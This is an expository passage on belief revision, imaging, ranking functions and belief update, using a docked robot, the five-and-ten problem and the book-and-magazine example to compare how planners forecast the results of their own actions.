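Once the robot is certain it will stay, preservation no longer applies, since K contains "I do not leave". Inclusion excludes nothing either, because K + leave contains every sentence. The remaining postulates require only that the forecast be consistent and logically closed, include "I leave", and fit with the forecasts for related suppositions. To show how weak these requirements are, the encyclopedia describes a rule that satisfies the AGM postulates but expands K only when the input is compatible with it,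 and otherwise replaces K with the consequences of the input. A robot using this rule would forecast only that it had left and whatever follows logically from that, so it would have no opinion about where the corridor leads.

The encyclopedia calls success the most controversial postulate, because a sensible person may find some claims so implausible that nothing would make her accept them. Several theories therefore let the agent reject an incredible input and keep its beliefs as they were. This would be a mistake for a planner. If it were sure it would stay and asked what would happen if it left, it would get back its beliefs about staying. An agent can suppose an action without finding it credible, so success is much easier to defend for forecasts than for learning.

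### Two rankings of the same worlds

Adam Grove showed in 1988 how to represent revision with possible worlds. The innermost sphere contains the worlds the agent thinks possible, which are those where everything in K is true. Each larger sphere around it adds worlds the agent finds less plausible. To revise by A, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains any world where A is true and takes all the A-worlds in it. The new belief set consists of the sentences true in all of those worlds. Lewis used similar spheres for counterfactuals, but he centred them on a single world instead of the whole set of worlds the agent thinks possible.

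Grove proved that this construction yields exactly the revisions that satisfy all eight postulates. When there are finitely many worlds, it is easy to check that the construction satisfies them. Postulates 1, 2, 5 and 6 hold because the result always comes from a non-empty set of A-worlds, and that set doesn't depend on how A is phrased. If A is compatible with K, the innermost sphere contains A-worlds, so the agent only discards the worlds in that sphere where A is false, as 3 and 4 require. If B is true in some of the most plausible A-worlds, those are also the most plausible worlds where A and B are both true, so 7 and 8 hold. If B is true in none of them, (K ∗ A) + B contains every sentence, so 7 holds trivially and 8 does not apply.

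The robot in the dock ranks four worlds by plausibility, giving lower numbers to more plausible worlds. An alarm is sounding in exactly the worlds where the corridor is blocked.

| World | Robot | Corridor | Clear-corridor ranking | Emergency ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | clear | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | leaves | clear | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | stays | blocked | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | leaves | blocked | 2 | 1 |

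Under either ranking, the robot believes that it stays and that the corridor is clear. Both rankings are systems of spheres, so revision with either one satisfies every AGM postulate. To revise by "I leave", the robot compares worlds 2 and 4. Under the clear-corridor ranking, world 2 is more plausible, so the robot predicts that the corridor will be clear. Under the emergency ranking, the robot reasons that it would leave only if the alarm sounded, so world 4 is more plausible and it predicts that the corridor will be blocked.

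A technician who finds the dock empty should reason in the second way and look for a fire. The planner should not, because sending the robot out with a spare part does not set off an alarm. A system that uses one ranking both to interpret surprising news and to predict the effects of its own actions will get one of these wrong. Switching to imaging would not settle the matter. The robot considers only world 1 possible, so imaging also has to move from there to either world 2 or world 4, and the selection function determines which.

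Gärdenfors advised that an agent should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, so it should usually keep a law of nature and give up a particular fact. That is sensible advice for someone who learns something surprising. But the robot's most law-like relevant belief is that it leaves only during an alarm, and "the alarm is silent" is a particular fact, so following the advice leads to the emergency ranking.

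How the agent formed its beliefs may be a better guide. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob infers her vote from the party's support and his basic belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her vote and Bob doesn't. Similarly, a robot that has looked down the corridor can keep its belief that the corridor is clear when it supposes that it leaves, but a robot that inferred this from the fact that nobody had sent it out would lose the belief. Storing the basic beliefs separately, as a *belief base*, preserves this difference, which a belief set alone does not record.

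In 1999 Rohit Parikh proposed a further rule that would protect beliefs unrelated to the input. It treats two parts of a belief set as unrelated if they can be stated without any basic sentence in common. "I stay" and "the corridor is clear" pass that test, so the rule yields the forecast that the corridor is clear. But "I am in the dock" and "my battery is charging" also pass, so the robot would forecast that it will still be charging halfway down the corridor. Adding the belief "I charge only in the dock" does not help, because it already follows from "I am in the dock" and so leaves the belief set unchanged.

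### Why a planner cannot simply store "if I left"

Having worked out a forecast, a planner might want to store it as one more belief, such as "if I leave, the corridor is clear". The obvious rule for doing so is the *Ramsey test*. Frank Ramsey remarked in 1929 that two people who argue about "if p, will q?" while in doubt about p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". Stalnaker and others extended the idea to conditions that the agent believes false. Writing A ⇒ X for "if A, then X", the test is

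A ⇒ X is in K exactly when X is in K ∗ A.

Gärdenfors (1986) proved in *Belief revisions and the Ramsey test for conditionals* that belief sets containing such conditionals cannot satisfy the AGM postulates, except in trivial cases. The test implies *monotony*, which means that if everything in K is also in a larger belief set H, then everything in K ∗ A is also in H ∗ A. This is because if X is in K ∗ A, then A ⇒ X is in K by the test. Since H includes K, A ⇒ X is also in H, so X is in H ∗ A by the test again.

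Monotony conflicts with preservation, for example when we change the robot's program so that it leaves the dock only if the alarm sounds or the charger fails. The robot believes this rule and at first knows nothing about the alarm or the charger.

1. Tell the robot that the alarm is silent. It may still leave, because the charger may have failed. When it supposes leaving, preservation keeps both the rule and "the alarm is silent". By the Ramsey test, it now believes "if I leave, the alarm is silent" and "if I leave, the rule holds".
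2. Start again, and tell the robot only that the charger works. By the same reasoning, it believes "if I leave, the charger works".
3. Now tell it both facts. Each is compatible with what the robot already believed, so inclusion and preservation make it add the new fact and remove nothing, and the order of telling makes no difference. It therefore has all three conditionals. It has also become certain that it will stay.
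4. Apply the Ramsey test in the other direction. On supposing that it leaves, the robot must believe that the alarm is silent, that the charger works, and that it leaves only if one of these is false. These beliefs are inconsistent with leaving. But leaving is not a contradiction, so postulate 5 requires a consistent result.

Gärdenfors tried to avoid this result by weakening the test, but in *Variations on the Ramsey test* (1987) he showed that several weaker forms lead to it too when combined with preservation.

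The robot's mistake is keeping an outdated conditional. "If I leave, the alarm is silent" was reasonable while the charger might have failed, but the robot should have dropped it on learning that the charger works. Factual beliefs do not have to be dropped in this way. The encyclopedia gives an example of the reverse, in which giving up a factual belief adds a conditional. Someone who stops believing that the man in the next hotel room is deaf comes to believe that practising the trumpet at midnight would keep him awake. This could not happen if giving up a belief only ever removed sentences.

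Isaac Levi responded by accepting the Ramsey test as a standard for when a conditional is acceptable, but denying that acceptable conditionals belong in the belief set. In *Conditional Logics of Belief Change*, Friedman and Halpern similarly use two languages. One describes the world, and the agent can learn only sentences in it. The other describes the agent's beliefs and how they would change. Friedman and Halpern also distinguish the agent's state from its belief set, so two agents can agree on every fact but revise differently, as in the example of the two rankings of the dock. The theorem no longer applies, because adding a fact to the agent's beliefs may change which conditionals hold. Many other solutions exist, but according to the encyclopedia's entry, revised in July 2026, there is still no form of AGM revision generally recognised as dealing adequately with conditionals.

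A planner can handle this by storing the ranking and working out each forecast when it needs it. If it saves forecasts, it must also record which beliefs each one depended on and discard the forecast when a relevant belief changes, even if the new information contradicts nothing the planner had stored. It cannot safely merge its forecasts with another robot's, since the robots in steps 1 and 2 each had reasonable conditionals that were inconsistent when combined. And if an engineer tells it "if you leave at night, the doors will be locked", the planner has to change the ranking, not just add the sentence to its beliefs.

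Imaging avoids this obstacle because it violates preservation. In step 1, a robot that images on leaving, with the charger held fixed, moves some of its probability to worlds where it leaves although the charger works. It gives up its certainty about its own rule and does not infer that the charger has failed. Stalnaker's conditional is also true or false in each world, so the robot can store it and learn about it like any other proposition.

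### Probabilities for excluded actions

The robot can conclude from plain beliefs that the corridor would be clear, but not how likely that is. A planner that ranks actions by expected utility needs that probability, and some probabilistic theories can supply it even for an action of probability zero.

*Popper functions*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. The agent has a value c(X | A) for every possible condition A, including conditions it is certain are false. For each such A the values obey the ordinary laws of probability, and values for different conditions fit together by the rule

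c(X and Y | A) = c(X | A) × c(Y | X and A).

When c(A) is above zero, the rule reduces to the usual ratio. When c(A) is zero, the robot can still have a value for c(clear | leave), but the laws for Popper functions allow both 0.9 and 0.1, so they don't determine the forecast.

Cross (2000), in *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions*, proved that one can always describe imaging on A as conditioning a Popper function on some proposition that entails A. The observer who forges the general's order does something similar when she conditions on the forgery. But Cross's result holds for any method of changing beliefs that meets some minimal requirements, so it is not evidence that imaging and conditioning are especially closely related. It also doesn't specify which stronger proposition a designer should use.

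As Hunter (2016) describes them in *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*, Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* give each world a numerical rank, its degree of implausibility, with at least one world at zero. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at zero. To take in a report of A with strength d, it adds d to the rank of every world where A is false, then lowers all the ranks equally so that the lowest is zero again.

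Under the clear-corridor ranking, worlds 1 to 4 have ranks 0, 1, 1 and 2. A report of strength 3 that the robot has left adds 3 to worlds 1 and 3, giving 3, 1, 4 and 2. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 0, 3 and 1. The robot now believes that it is out in a clear corridor, and the new rank of world 4 is how firmly it believes that the corridor is clear. A report of strength 1 would have given 0, 0, 1 and 1, leaving the robot unsure whether it had left. If d is greater than the rank of the most plausible A-world, the new beliefs are those of AGM revision. Unlike the eight postulates, Spohn's rule also produces a new ranking, so the robot can then suppose a further action, such as turning left at the end of the corridor.

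Hunter extends the ranks to infinite values. In his example, an owner gives rank 10 to worlds where his dog is overweight and an infinite rank to worlds where it can fly. Five reports of strength 2 bring the overweight worlds level with the others, but no finite number of such reports does this for the flying worlds. The owner can still accept that if his dog can fly, it has hollow bones, by reordering the flying worlds among themselves. In the same way, a planner can forecast the result of an action it is sure it will not take by comparing only the worlds where it performs the action, even if they all have infinite rank.

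But one cannot multiply ranks by utilities and take an average. Boutilier (1993), in *The Probability of a Possibility*, therefore gives each world both a degree of plausibility and a weight. To suppose A, the agent finds the most plausible A-worlds, as in Grove's spheres, and uses the weights only among them:

P(X ↑ A) = (weight of the most plausible A-worlds where X is true) / (weight of all the most plausible A-worlds).

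Suppose the robot finds worlds 2 and 4 equally plausible, and their weights are 9 and 1. After AGM revision by "I leave", the robot has no opinion about whether the corridor is clear, whereas Boutilier's rule gives a probability of 0.9 that it is. If delivering the part is worth 10, the trip costs 2, and the delivery succeeds only if the corridor is clear, leaving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. Under the emergency ranking, world 4 alone is the most plausible, so the probability of a clear corridor is zero whatever the weights are.

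Boutilier proves that his rule agrees with ordinary conditioning whenever A has a probability above zero, and that the sentences it makes certain obey the AGM postulates. He also shows that the rule is a form of general imaging, which Gärdenfors had thought fundamentally incompatible with conditioning. It qualifies because it moves the probability of every world where A is false to the same A-worlds in the same proportions. Differences among those worlds therefore don't affect where their probability goes, although imaging appeals to a planner mainly because it can preserve such differences.

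Say the docked robot has credence 0.5 that its battery is full. When the robot supposes that it leaves, imaging with the battery held fixed keeps this credence at 0.5. In Boutilier's model, the weights of the worlds where it leaves do not depend on the robot's present credences, so they could give a full battery a probability of 0.9, as if deciding to leave would charge it. Boutilier acknowledges that the freedom to choose these weights is unsatisfying in practice, and leaves open how present probabilities should constrain them.

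A designer might avoid zeros by giving every action some small probability. Boutilier replies that ruling out remote possibilities lets a program use logical rules, whose conclusions do not depend on whatever else it knows. Demski and Garrabrant raise the more serious objection that a defined forecast may still be a bad one. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It might take the right one if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane and would do other harmful things. When the agent conditions on "I go right", it forecasts disaster, so it keeps going left. The emergency ranking leads to the same error, with ranks instead of small probabilities. Imaging avoids the error if the closest world in which the agent goes right is one where its circuits are intact.

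Making the agent occasionally try each action would correct some of these forecasts. If the robot left its dock on a few random nights, it would find the corridor clear. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Even then, an unpredictable action may have a different result from the same action done habitually. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or would dismiss it as an anomaly, but an applicant who steals as a matter of policy would not get the job.

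### The five-and-ten problem

In the cases so far, the agent believes it will not perform a certain action. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss an agent that can *prove* facts about its own choice. The agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It knows its own program and the program of its environment, which gives it whichever bill it chooses.

The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

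The explanation uses Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Assume that P is provable. The agent will eventually find the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the five.
2. The environment then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten. In this logic "if A, then X" means "either not A, or X", so the second half of P is true as well.
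4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would accept whichever proof it found first, starting with the shortest, and would take the ten in this simple environment. The problem returns if the environment is replaced with a more complicated program that always pays the same amounts, because the shortest proof may then be a spurious one that bypasses the complications. A little uncertainty doesn't remove the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this choice can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

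The error occurs at step 3, and Bob would have the same difficulty with his taps if he were certain which one he would turn. A person who is sure of taking the ten can harmlessly believe something silly about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five". The formal agent's silly belief is about the better option, so the agent rejects that option, which makes the belief true.

An agent that forecasts with AGM revision would not go wrong at step 3. A sentence it believed only because it was not taking the ten could lose its support once it supposed taking the ten. Postulate 5 also prevents it from forecasting both 0 and 10, and the ranking determines which one it forecasts. If it holds the belief "the environment pays whatever I take" more firmly than any belief about its own choice, it forecasts 10. A proof of P then no longer makes it take the five, so the argument fails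 at step 1. Gärdenfors's advice to keep laws and give up particular facts works well here, although it misled the robot in the dock. A forecast should keep rules that connect an action to its effects, such as the payment rule, and be ready to drop rules that connect an action to its causes, such as "I leave only during an alarm". Imaging also gives 10 if the closest world where the agent takes the ten has the same payment rule. But the AGM postulates also allow a ranking that gives 0, and imaging allows a selection function that gives 0.

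Both rules also assume a possible world in which the agent takes the ten. If the agent's logic includes everything it can prove about programs, "I take the ten" is a contradiction for an agent that provably takes the five. Under AGM revision, the agent then believes every sentence, including every claim about the payment, and imaging has no world to move probability to. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent must sometimes reason about logical impossibilities, which most existing theories of counterfactuals do not allow.

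A designer can restore the missing world by using a weaker logic. AGM revision requires only that the agent's logic include the rules for "and", "or" and "not". If the logic has no other rules, "my program outputs ten" may be true or false. The agent must still give up a belief to suppose it. It could give up the belief that its hardware runs the program correctly, and imagine a malfunction, as with the cosmic ray. Or it could give up its belief about what the program outputs. Every copy of the program would then give a different output too, including the copy that a predictor ran yesterday, so in Newcomb's problem an agent that supposed taking one box would forecast the million.

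## A book and a magazine: what an action leaves unchanged

The robot in its dock and the agent choosing between two bills both had to suppose something they were certain would not happen. But AGM revision also gave the robot a bad forecast before it had checked the alarm, when leaving contradicted nothing it believed. The best-known example of this problem involves a book and a magazine, and Eva and colleagues trace it to a 1986 paper by the computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg. *Relevance in Belief Update* (Aravanis 2021) retells the version by Katsuno and Mendelzon, who added a robot.

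You look into a badly lit room and see a book and a magazine, one on the table and the other on the floor, but you can't tell which is which. You tell a robot to put the book on the floor. The robot will move the book if it is on the table and do nothing if it is already on the floor. Where will the magazine be when the robot has finished?

If somebody in the room had told you that the book was on the floor, you could have worked out that the magazine was on the table. You can't work that out from the order to the robot, because the book will end up on the floor wherever it started, and the robot will not touch the magazine.

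### Four rules for one supposition

Say your credence is 0.7 that the book is on the table and the magazine on the floor, and 0.3 that it is the other way round. Applying each rule to "the book is on the floor" gives these results:

| World | Book | Magazine | Credence now | Conditioning | Imaging | AGM revision | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | table | floor | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | excluded | excluded |
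| 2 | floor | table | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | possible | possible |
| 3 | floor | floor | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | excluded | possible |
| 4 | table | table | 0 | 0 | 0 | excluded | excluded |

Conditioning discards world 1 and scales up world 2, so the probability that the magazine is on the table is 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. It would still be 1 if you had started with a credence of 0.99 in world 1.

AGM revision gives the same forecast without the numbers. You believe that exactly one of the two, the book or the magazine, is on the table. The input is compatible with that belief, so preservation requires you to keep it, which implies that the magazine is on the table. Ranking your beliefs by how firmly you hold them would not help, because the ranking matters only when the input contradicts what you believe.

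Imaging moves the probability of world 1 to the closest world in which the book is on the floor. If we keep the magazine where it is, this is world 3, which receives the whole 0.7. World 2 keeps its 0.3 because the book is already on the floor there. The table will therefore be empty with probability 0.7. Update makes the same moves between worlds but without probabilities, so it leaves open whether the table is empty or has the magazine on it.

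### A plan to get the magazine onto the table

Suppose a visitor is coming, and having the magazine on the table when she arrives is worth 10 points. Ordering the robot to put the book on the floor loses 1 point. Ordering it to put the magazine on the table loses 3, because the robot may have to pick the magazine up from the floor. You can also do nothing.

| Order | Expected utility by conditioning | Expected utility by imaging |
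|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Put the book on the floor | 1 × 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 |
| Put the magazine on the table | 1 × 10 − 3 = 7 | 1 × 10 − 3 = 7 |

A planner that conditions on the result of each order will order the book put on the floor, and the visitor will probably find an empty table. The order is worse than doing nothing, since it carries a penalty of 1 and does not move the magazine. A planner that uses AGM revision makes the same mistake when it looks for a plan that is sure to work. It treats "put the book on the floor" as guaranteed to work, so it also has no reason to check the table afterwards.

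The planner could avoid this by treating the book's positions before and after the move as separate facts. It would then need beliefs about which facts stay the same from one moment to the next.

### From databases to Aunt Agatha's living room

Computer scientists first encountered this problem in databases. According to Eva and colleagues, Keller and Winslett proposed in 1985 that a database needs "knowledge-adding" changes for new information about a static world and "change-recording" changes for when the world itself has changed. Suppose a payroll database records that Joe and Ann earn the same salary, but not what it is. A clerk who learns Joe's salary also learns Ann's. But if Joe gets a raise, she should stop assuming that the two salaries are equal.

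Dalal did not accept the distinction. His 1988 paper, *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, still proposed using a revision rule for database updates. The rule measures the distance between two worlds by how many basic facts differ, and keeps the worlds that fit the new information and are nearest to *any* world the database allows. World 2 already fits "the book is on the floor", while world 3 is one change away from world 1. Dalal's rule therefore drops world 3 and leaves only world 2, where the magazine is on the table. The same measure of distance would give the right forecast if we applied it to worlds 1 and 2 separately.

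Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, did this for robots while criticising a method by Ginsberg and David Smith. Their method stores a list of sentences about the world. To work out the effect of an action, it adds a sentence describing the result and keeps as many of the old sentences as are consistent with it.

Winslett's main example is Aunt Agatha's living room, where a robot called Tyro moves the furniture. The floor has two ventilation ducts, each with space for one object. The stored list places the television on duct 1, a birdcage on duct 2 and a magazine on the floor. It does not give the newspaper's location, but the newspaper must be on the floor because both ducts are occupied. Tyro then moves the television to the floor. Ginsberg and Smith's method keeps the entries for the birdcage and the magazine, but nothing on the list now implies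 that the newspaper is on the floor. The method therefore allows that the newspaper has moved to duct 1. It does not allow this for the magazine, although the two differ only in that the list records the magazine's location.

Winslett argued that the method makes the smallest change to the *description* of the world, when it should make the smallest change to the world itself. In the book and magazine example, keeping the sentence "exactly one of them is on the table" changes the description very little, but if the book started on the table, it requires the magazine to have moved there from the floor.

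Her *possible models approach* changes each world the agent thinks possible as little as it can to make the action's result true. A change is minimal if no other way of getting the result alters only some of the facts that this change alters. From world 1, moving to world 3 alters only the book's position, while moving to world 2 alters both the book's and the magazine's, so world 3 is the minimal change. World 2 stays as it is because the result is already true there. The agent then treats all the resulting worlds as possible, here worlds 2 and 3.

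Winslett compares which facts change and not how many. In another of her examples, the newspaper is on duct 2, and Tyro puts the television on duct 1. If both ducts are blocked, the room becomes stuffy. If the newspaper stays where it is, four facts change:

- the television is no longer on the floor;
- it is on duct 1;
- duct 1 is blocked;
- the room is stuffy.

If the newspaper falls to the floor instead, the first three facts change, and so do three others: the newspaper is no longer on duct 2, it is on the floor, and duct 2 is open. Neither set of changes contains the other, so both outcomes remain possible. If we chose the outcome with the fewest changes, only the first outcome would remain.

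The approach also needs two pieces of information from the designer. One is a list of protected sentences that must stay true after any action, such as "only one object fits on a duct". If the book and the magazine hung from opposite ends of a rope over a pulley, "exactly one of them is up" would be a protected sentence, because lowering the book would raise the magazine. Without the pulley, you might believe that sentence just as firmly, but you would not keep believing it after the book was lowered.

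The designer may also have to decide which kinds of facts are harder to change. When Tyro takes the television off duct 1, the plain rule allows six outcomes. In three of them, the birdcage has slid from duct 2 to duct 1, because this keeps duct 1 blocked and so avoids one of the other changes. If changes of position count as more serious than changes in ventilation, the only outcome left is the one in which everything else stays put.

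### The postulates for update

In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992) generalised this approach. They argued that no single set of postulates suits every change of belief, and proposed a separate set for changes in the world, including those a robot makes.

K ⋄ A is the update of the belief set K by A. In Eva and colleagues' formulation, four of the nine KM postulates match AGM postulates exactly: closure, success, extensionality and superexpansion. The other five are:

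| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | If A ∈ K, then K ⋄ A = K | If the agent already believes A, nothing changes. |
| Consistency preservation | If K and A are each consistent, so is K ⋄ A | A possible result never leads from consistent beliefs to inconsistent ones. |
| Reciprocity | If B ∈ K ⋄ A and A ∈ K ⋄ B, then K ⋄ A = K ⋄ B | If A brings B with it and B brings A with it, both lead to the same beliefs. |
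| Primeness | If K allows only one world, K ⋄ (A or B) ⊆ Cn((K ⋄ A) ∪ (K ⋄ B)) | For an agent with no uncertainty, updating by "A or B" gives nothing beyond what follows from the two separate updates together. |
| **Compositionality** | If [K] = [K′] ∪ [K″], then [K ⋄ A] = [K′ ⋄ A] ∪ [K″ ⋄ A] | The agent can divide its possible worlds into groups, update each group separately and put the results together. |

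In the last row, [K] is the set of worlds in which everything in K is true. The list omits Preservation, so you can give up "exactly one of them is on the table" even though the input is compatible with it.

Compositionality is what makes update work world by world. If we keep dividing the groups until each contains a single world, we get

[K ⋄ A] = the union of [w ⋄ A] over all worlds w in [K],

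where w ⋄ A is the result for an agent who is certain that w is the actual world. In the example, [K] contains worlds 1 and 2. Someone certain of world 1 expects the table to be empty after the robot's visit, which is world 3. Someone certain of world 2 expects no change. You don't know which of them is right, so you should think worlds 2 and 3 possible.

AGM revision violates this postulate. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the magazine's position are firm enough that, if it is certain of world 1, revising by "the book is on the floor" leads to world 3. If it is certain of world 2, revision leaves it there. But if it is unsure which of the two worlds it is in, revision leads to world 2 alone, so it becomes certain that the magazine will be on the table. Yet if it had first learned that the book was on the table, the same revision would have led it to expect an empty table. This is reasonable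 for an agent learning where the book *is*, because the news rules out world 1, but an order to move the book rules out nothing about where the book was.

In *Belief Update Revisited*, Lang pictures update as telling a robot to make A true. The robot observes the actual state of the world and makes A true by fixed rules, without reporting back to you. What it does depends on that state and not on your beliefs about it, so you can work out the result for each possible state separately.

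Katsuno and Mendelzon also proved a counterpart to Grove's theorem about spheres. An update rule satisfies their postulates exactly when each world can be given its own ranking of worlds by closeness, with that world first, so that the agent moves from each world it considers possible to the closest worlds where A is true. Grove's construction uses one ranking for the whole belief set. The KM rankings may also leave some pairs of worlds uncompared, as Winslett's approach does with the stuffy room and the fallen newspaper.

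### What the postulates leave open

Aravanis points out that an update rule can satisfy every KM postulate and still produce the belief that the magazine is on the table. The postulates require each world to be closest to itself, but they don't restrict the order of the others. A designer could count world 2 as closer to world 1 than world 3 is. The robot would then expect the magazine to end up on the table whenever it removed the book. Imaging with a selection function based on this odd ordering gives the magazine a probability of 1 of being on the table.

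To fix this, Aravanis adapts Parikh's rule, which protects beliefs unrelated to the input. The original rule doesn't help here because the only belief about the two objects, "exactly one of them is on the table", mentions both and cannot be split. But in any single world, the positions of the book and the magazine are separate facts, so Aravanis applies the rule inside each world and requires that facts unrelated to the input stay as they were. This excludes the jumping magazine. Like Parikh's original rule, though, the adapted rule would let the docked robot predict that it will keep charging after it leaves the dock. Aravanis adds information about causes to deal with such side effects.

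Not every action is an update, either. Lang shows that an action corresponds to some KM update only if it is possible in every world and repeating it changes nothing further. "Put the book on the floor" meets both conditions. "Move the book from the table to the floor, or from the floor to the table" fails the second, because doing it twice returns the book to where it started. So a planner can't forecast its result with a single KM update.

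Lang also objects to the common advice to use revision when the world is static and update when it changes. In his example, you believe that exactly one of Alice and Bob is in the office, and then you see Bob walk out. Bob was the one inside, so the office must now be empty. Updating by "Bob is not in the office" leaves open whether Alice is there, and revising by the same sentence leads you to believe that she is. To get the right answer, you can first revise by "Bob is in the office", which his exit shows was true, and then update by "Bob is not in the office". Similarly, if the robot reports that it had to lift the book off the table, you learn that the book was there, and you should conclude that the table is now empty.

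### Mixtures of credences

Katsuno and Mendelzon remarked that imaging resembles update with probabilities, and conditioning resembles revision with probabilities. We can make the resemblance more exact by looking at *mixtures*. A mixture of two credence functions c₁ and c₂ is a weighted average of them:

c(X) = a × c₁(X) + (1 − a) × c₂(X), for some number a between 0 and 1.

A rule *preserves mixtures* if applying it to the average gives the same result as applying it to c₁ and c₂ separately and then averaging with the same weights. Imaging does, and the proof takes three lines:

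c(X // A) = the sum of c(w) over all worlds w such that X is true in f(w, A)

= the sum of a × c₁(w) + (1 − a) × c₂(w) over the same worlds

= a × c₁(X // A) + (1 − a) × c₂(X // A).

The second line uses the same worlds as the first because the selection function f determines them, and f does not depend on anyone's credences.

Conditioning fails this test. Suppose Mia and Tom each glanced into the room. Mia is sure that either the book or the magazine is on the table, but Tom thinks the table might be empty.

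| | World 1: book on table, magazine on floor | World 2: book on floor, magazine on table | World 3: both on floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Tom | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Mia and Tom want the probability that the magazine is on the table, given that the book is on the floor. Conditioning gives 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 for Mia and 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 for Tom, which average to 0.75. If they average their credences first and then condition, they get 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Imaging gives 0.2 for Mia and 0.4 for Tom, which average to 0.3. They also get 0.3 if they average their credences first and then image.

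The two results for conditioning differ because Tom had a credence of 0.8 that the book was on the floor and Mia had a credence of 0.2. Conditioning the average therefore gives his opinion four times as much weight as hers: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The extra weight is sensible if they discover that the book is on the floor, since Tom's view of the room has turned out better. But if they order the robot to put the book there, its being on the floor doesn't show that Tom was right.

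Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* applies this to groups that average their opinions. With imaging, the group reaches the same result whether its members update before or after averaging, provided they agree on how probability moves between worlds. Two robots that share a selection function could therefore average their forecasts for an action without first exchanging all their credences.

Compositionality has the same form, as Eva and colleagues note, crediting the computer scientist Judea Pearl with the observation:

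Update: if [K] = [K′] ∪ [K″], then [K ⋄ A] = [K′ ⋄ A] ∪ [K″ ⋄ A].

If a probability function c equals a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₂, then imaging on A gives c(X // A) = a × c₁(X // A) + (1 − a) × c₂(X // A).

With both update and imaging, the agent can divide its uncertainty into parts, forecast the result for each part, and recombine the results in the way it divided the parts. Update combines the results by taking all the worlds in any of them, and imaging takes their weighted average.

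Gärdenfors (1982), in *Imaging and conditionalization*, proved the converse, that any rule that preserves mixtures is a form of general imaging. Every credence function is a mixture of functions that each assign probability 1 to a single world. Yours in the first example gives weight 0.7 to the function for world 1 and 0.3 to the function for world 2. If a rule preserves mixtures, its results for those two functions determine its result for yours. So the rule only has to specify, for each world and each supposition, what share of that world's probability goes to each other world, which is also what general imaging specifies.

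These shares must be the same for everyone, whatever their credences. Some broader definitions of imaging drop this requirement. Rens and Meyer (2017), in *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)*, propose a version that includes conditioning and argue that it can be used for both revision and update. *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) also presents conditioning and imaging as special cases of one method. By Gärdenfors's theorem, such a method can reproduce conditioning only if the shares depend on the agent's credences. The shares in Boutilier's rule must also depend on them, because the rule agrees with conditioning whenever the supposition has a probability above zero. Lewis's formula for causal decision theory does not always preserve mixtures either, because it conditions within each dependency hypothesis.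 If a hypothesis leaves the result of an action partly open, the agent's existing credences still affect the forecast under that hypothesis.

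## Lights in two rooms: how far revision and update can imitate each other

Revision and update gave different forecasts for the magazine, but Bonanno describes both as one procedure with a single setting changed, using a case about two closed rooms, A and B. Each room has a motion-activated light that stays on until someone turns it off by hand. You are standing outside and believe the lights are either both on or both off.

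In one version of the case, you are certain that nobody has entered either room, and a camera in room B sends you a photograph showing the light on. Since you believe that the lights match, you conclude that the light in room A is on too. In the other version, you get no photograph but see a robot go into room B. The robot can't turn the light off, and if the light was off, the robot has just turned it on. This doesn't change the light in room A, so you should now think that either both lights are on or only the one in B is.

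### One model with two selection functions

| World | Light in A | Light in B | Possible at first? | Closest world with B's light on (photograph) | Closest world with B's light on (robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | off | off | yes | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | on | no | not needed | not needed |
| 4 | on | off | no | not needed | not needed |

Bonanno uses the same worlds, initial beliefs and procedure for both versions. From each world you think possible, you go to the closest world where the light in B is on, and you believe whatever is true in all the worlds you reach. With the photograph, worlds 1 and 2 both lead to world 1, so you believe that both lights are on. With the robot, world 2 leads to world 3 instead, so you have no opinion about the light in A.

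Revision also works world by world in this model, but it differs from update by an extra condition on the selection function. Bonanno calls this condition *doxastic priority* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). If the input is true in some of the worlds the agent thinks possible, those worlds count as closer than any world the agent has excluded. World 1 is possible and has the light in B on, so the selection function must take world 2 to world 1, even though this changes both lights and going to world 3 would change only one. The condition corresponds exactly to preservation. A similar condition corresponds to postulate 8, and adding both to a model of update turns it into a model of AGM revision.

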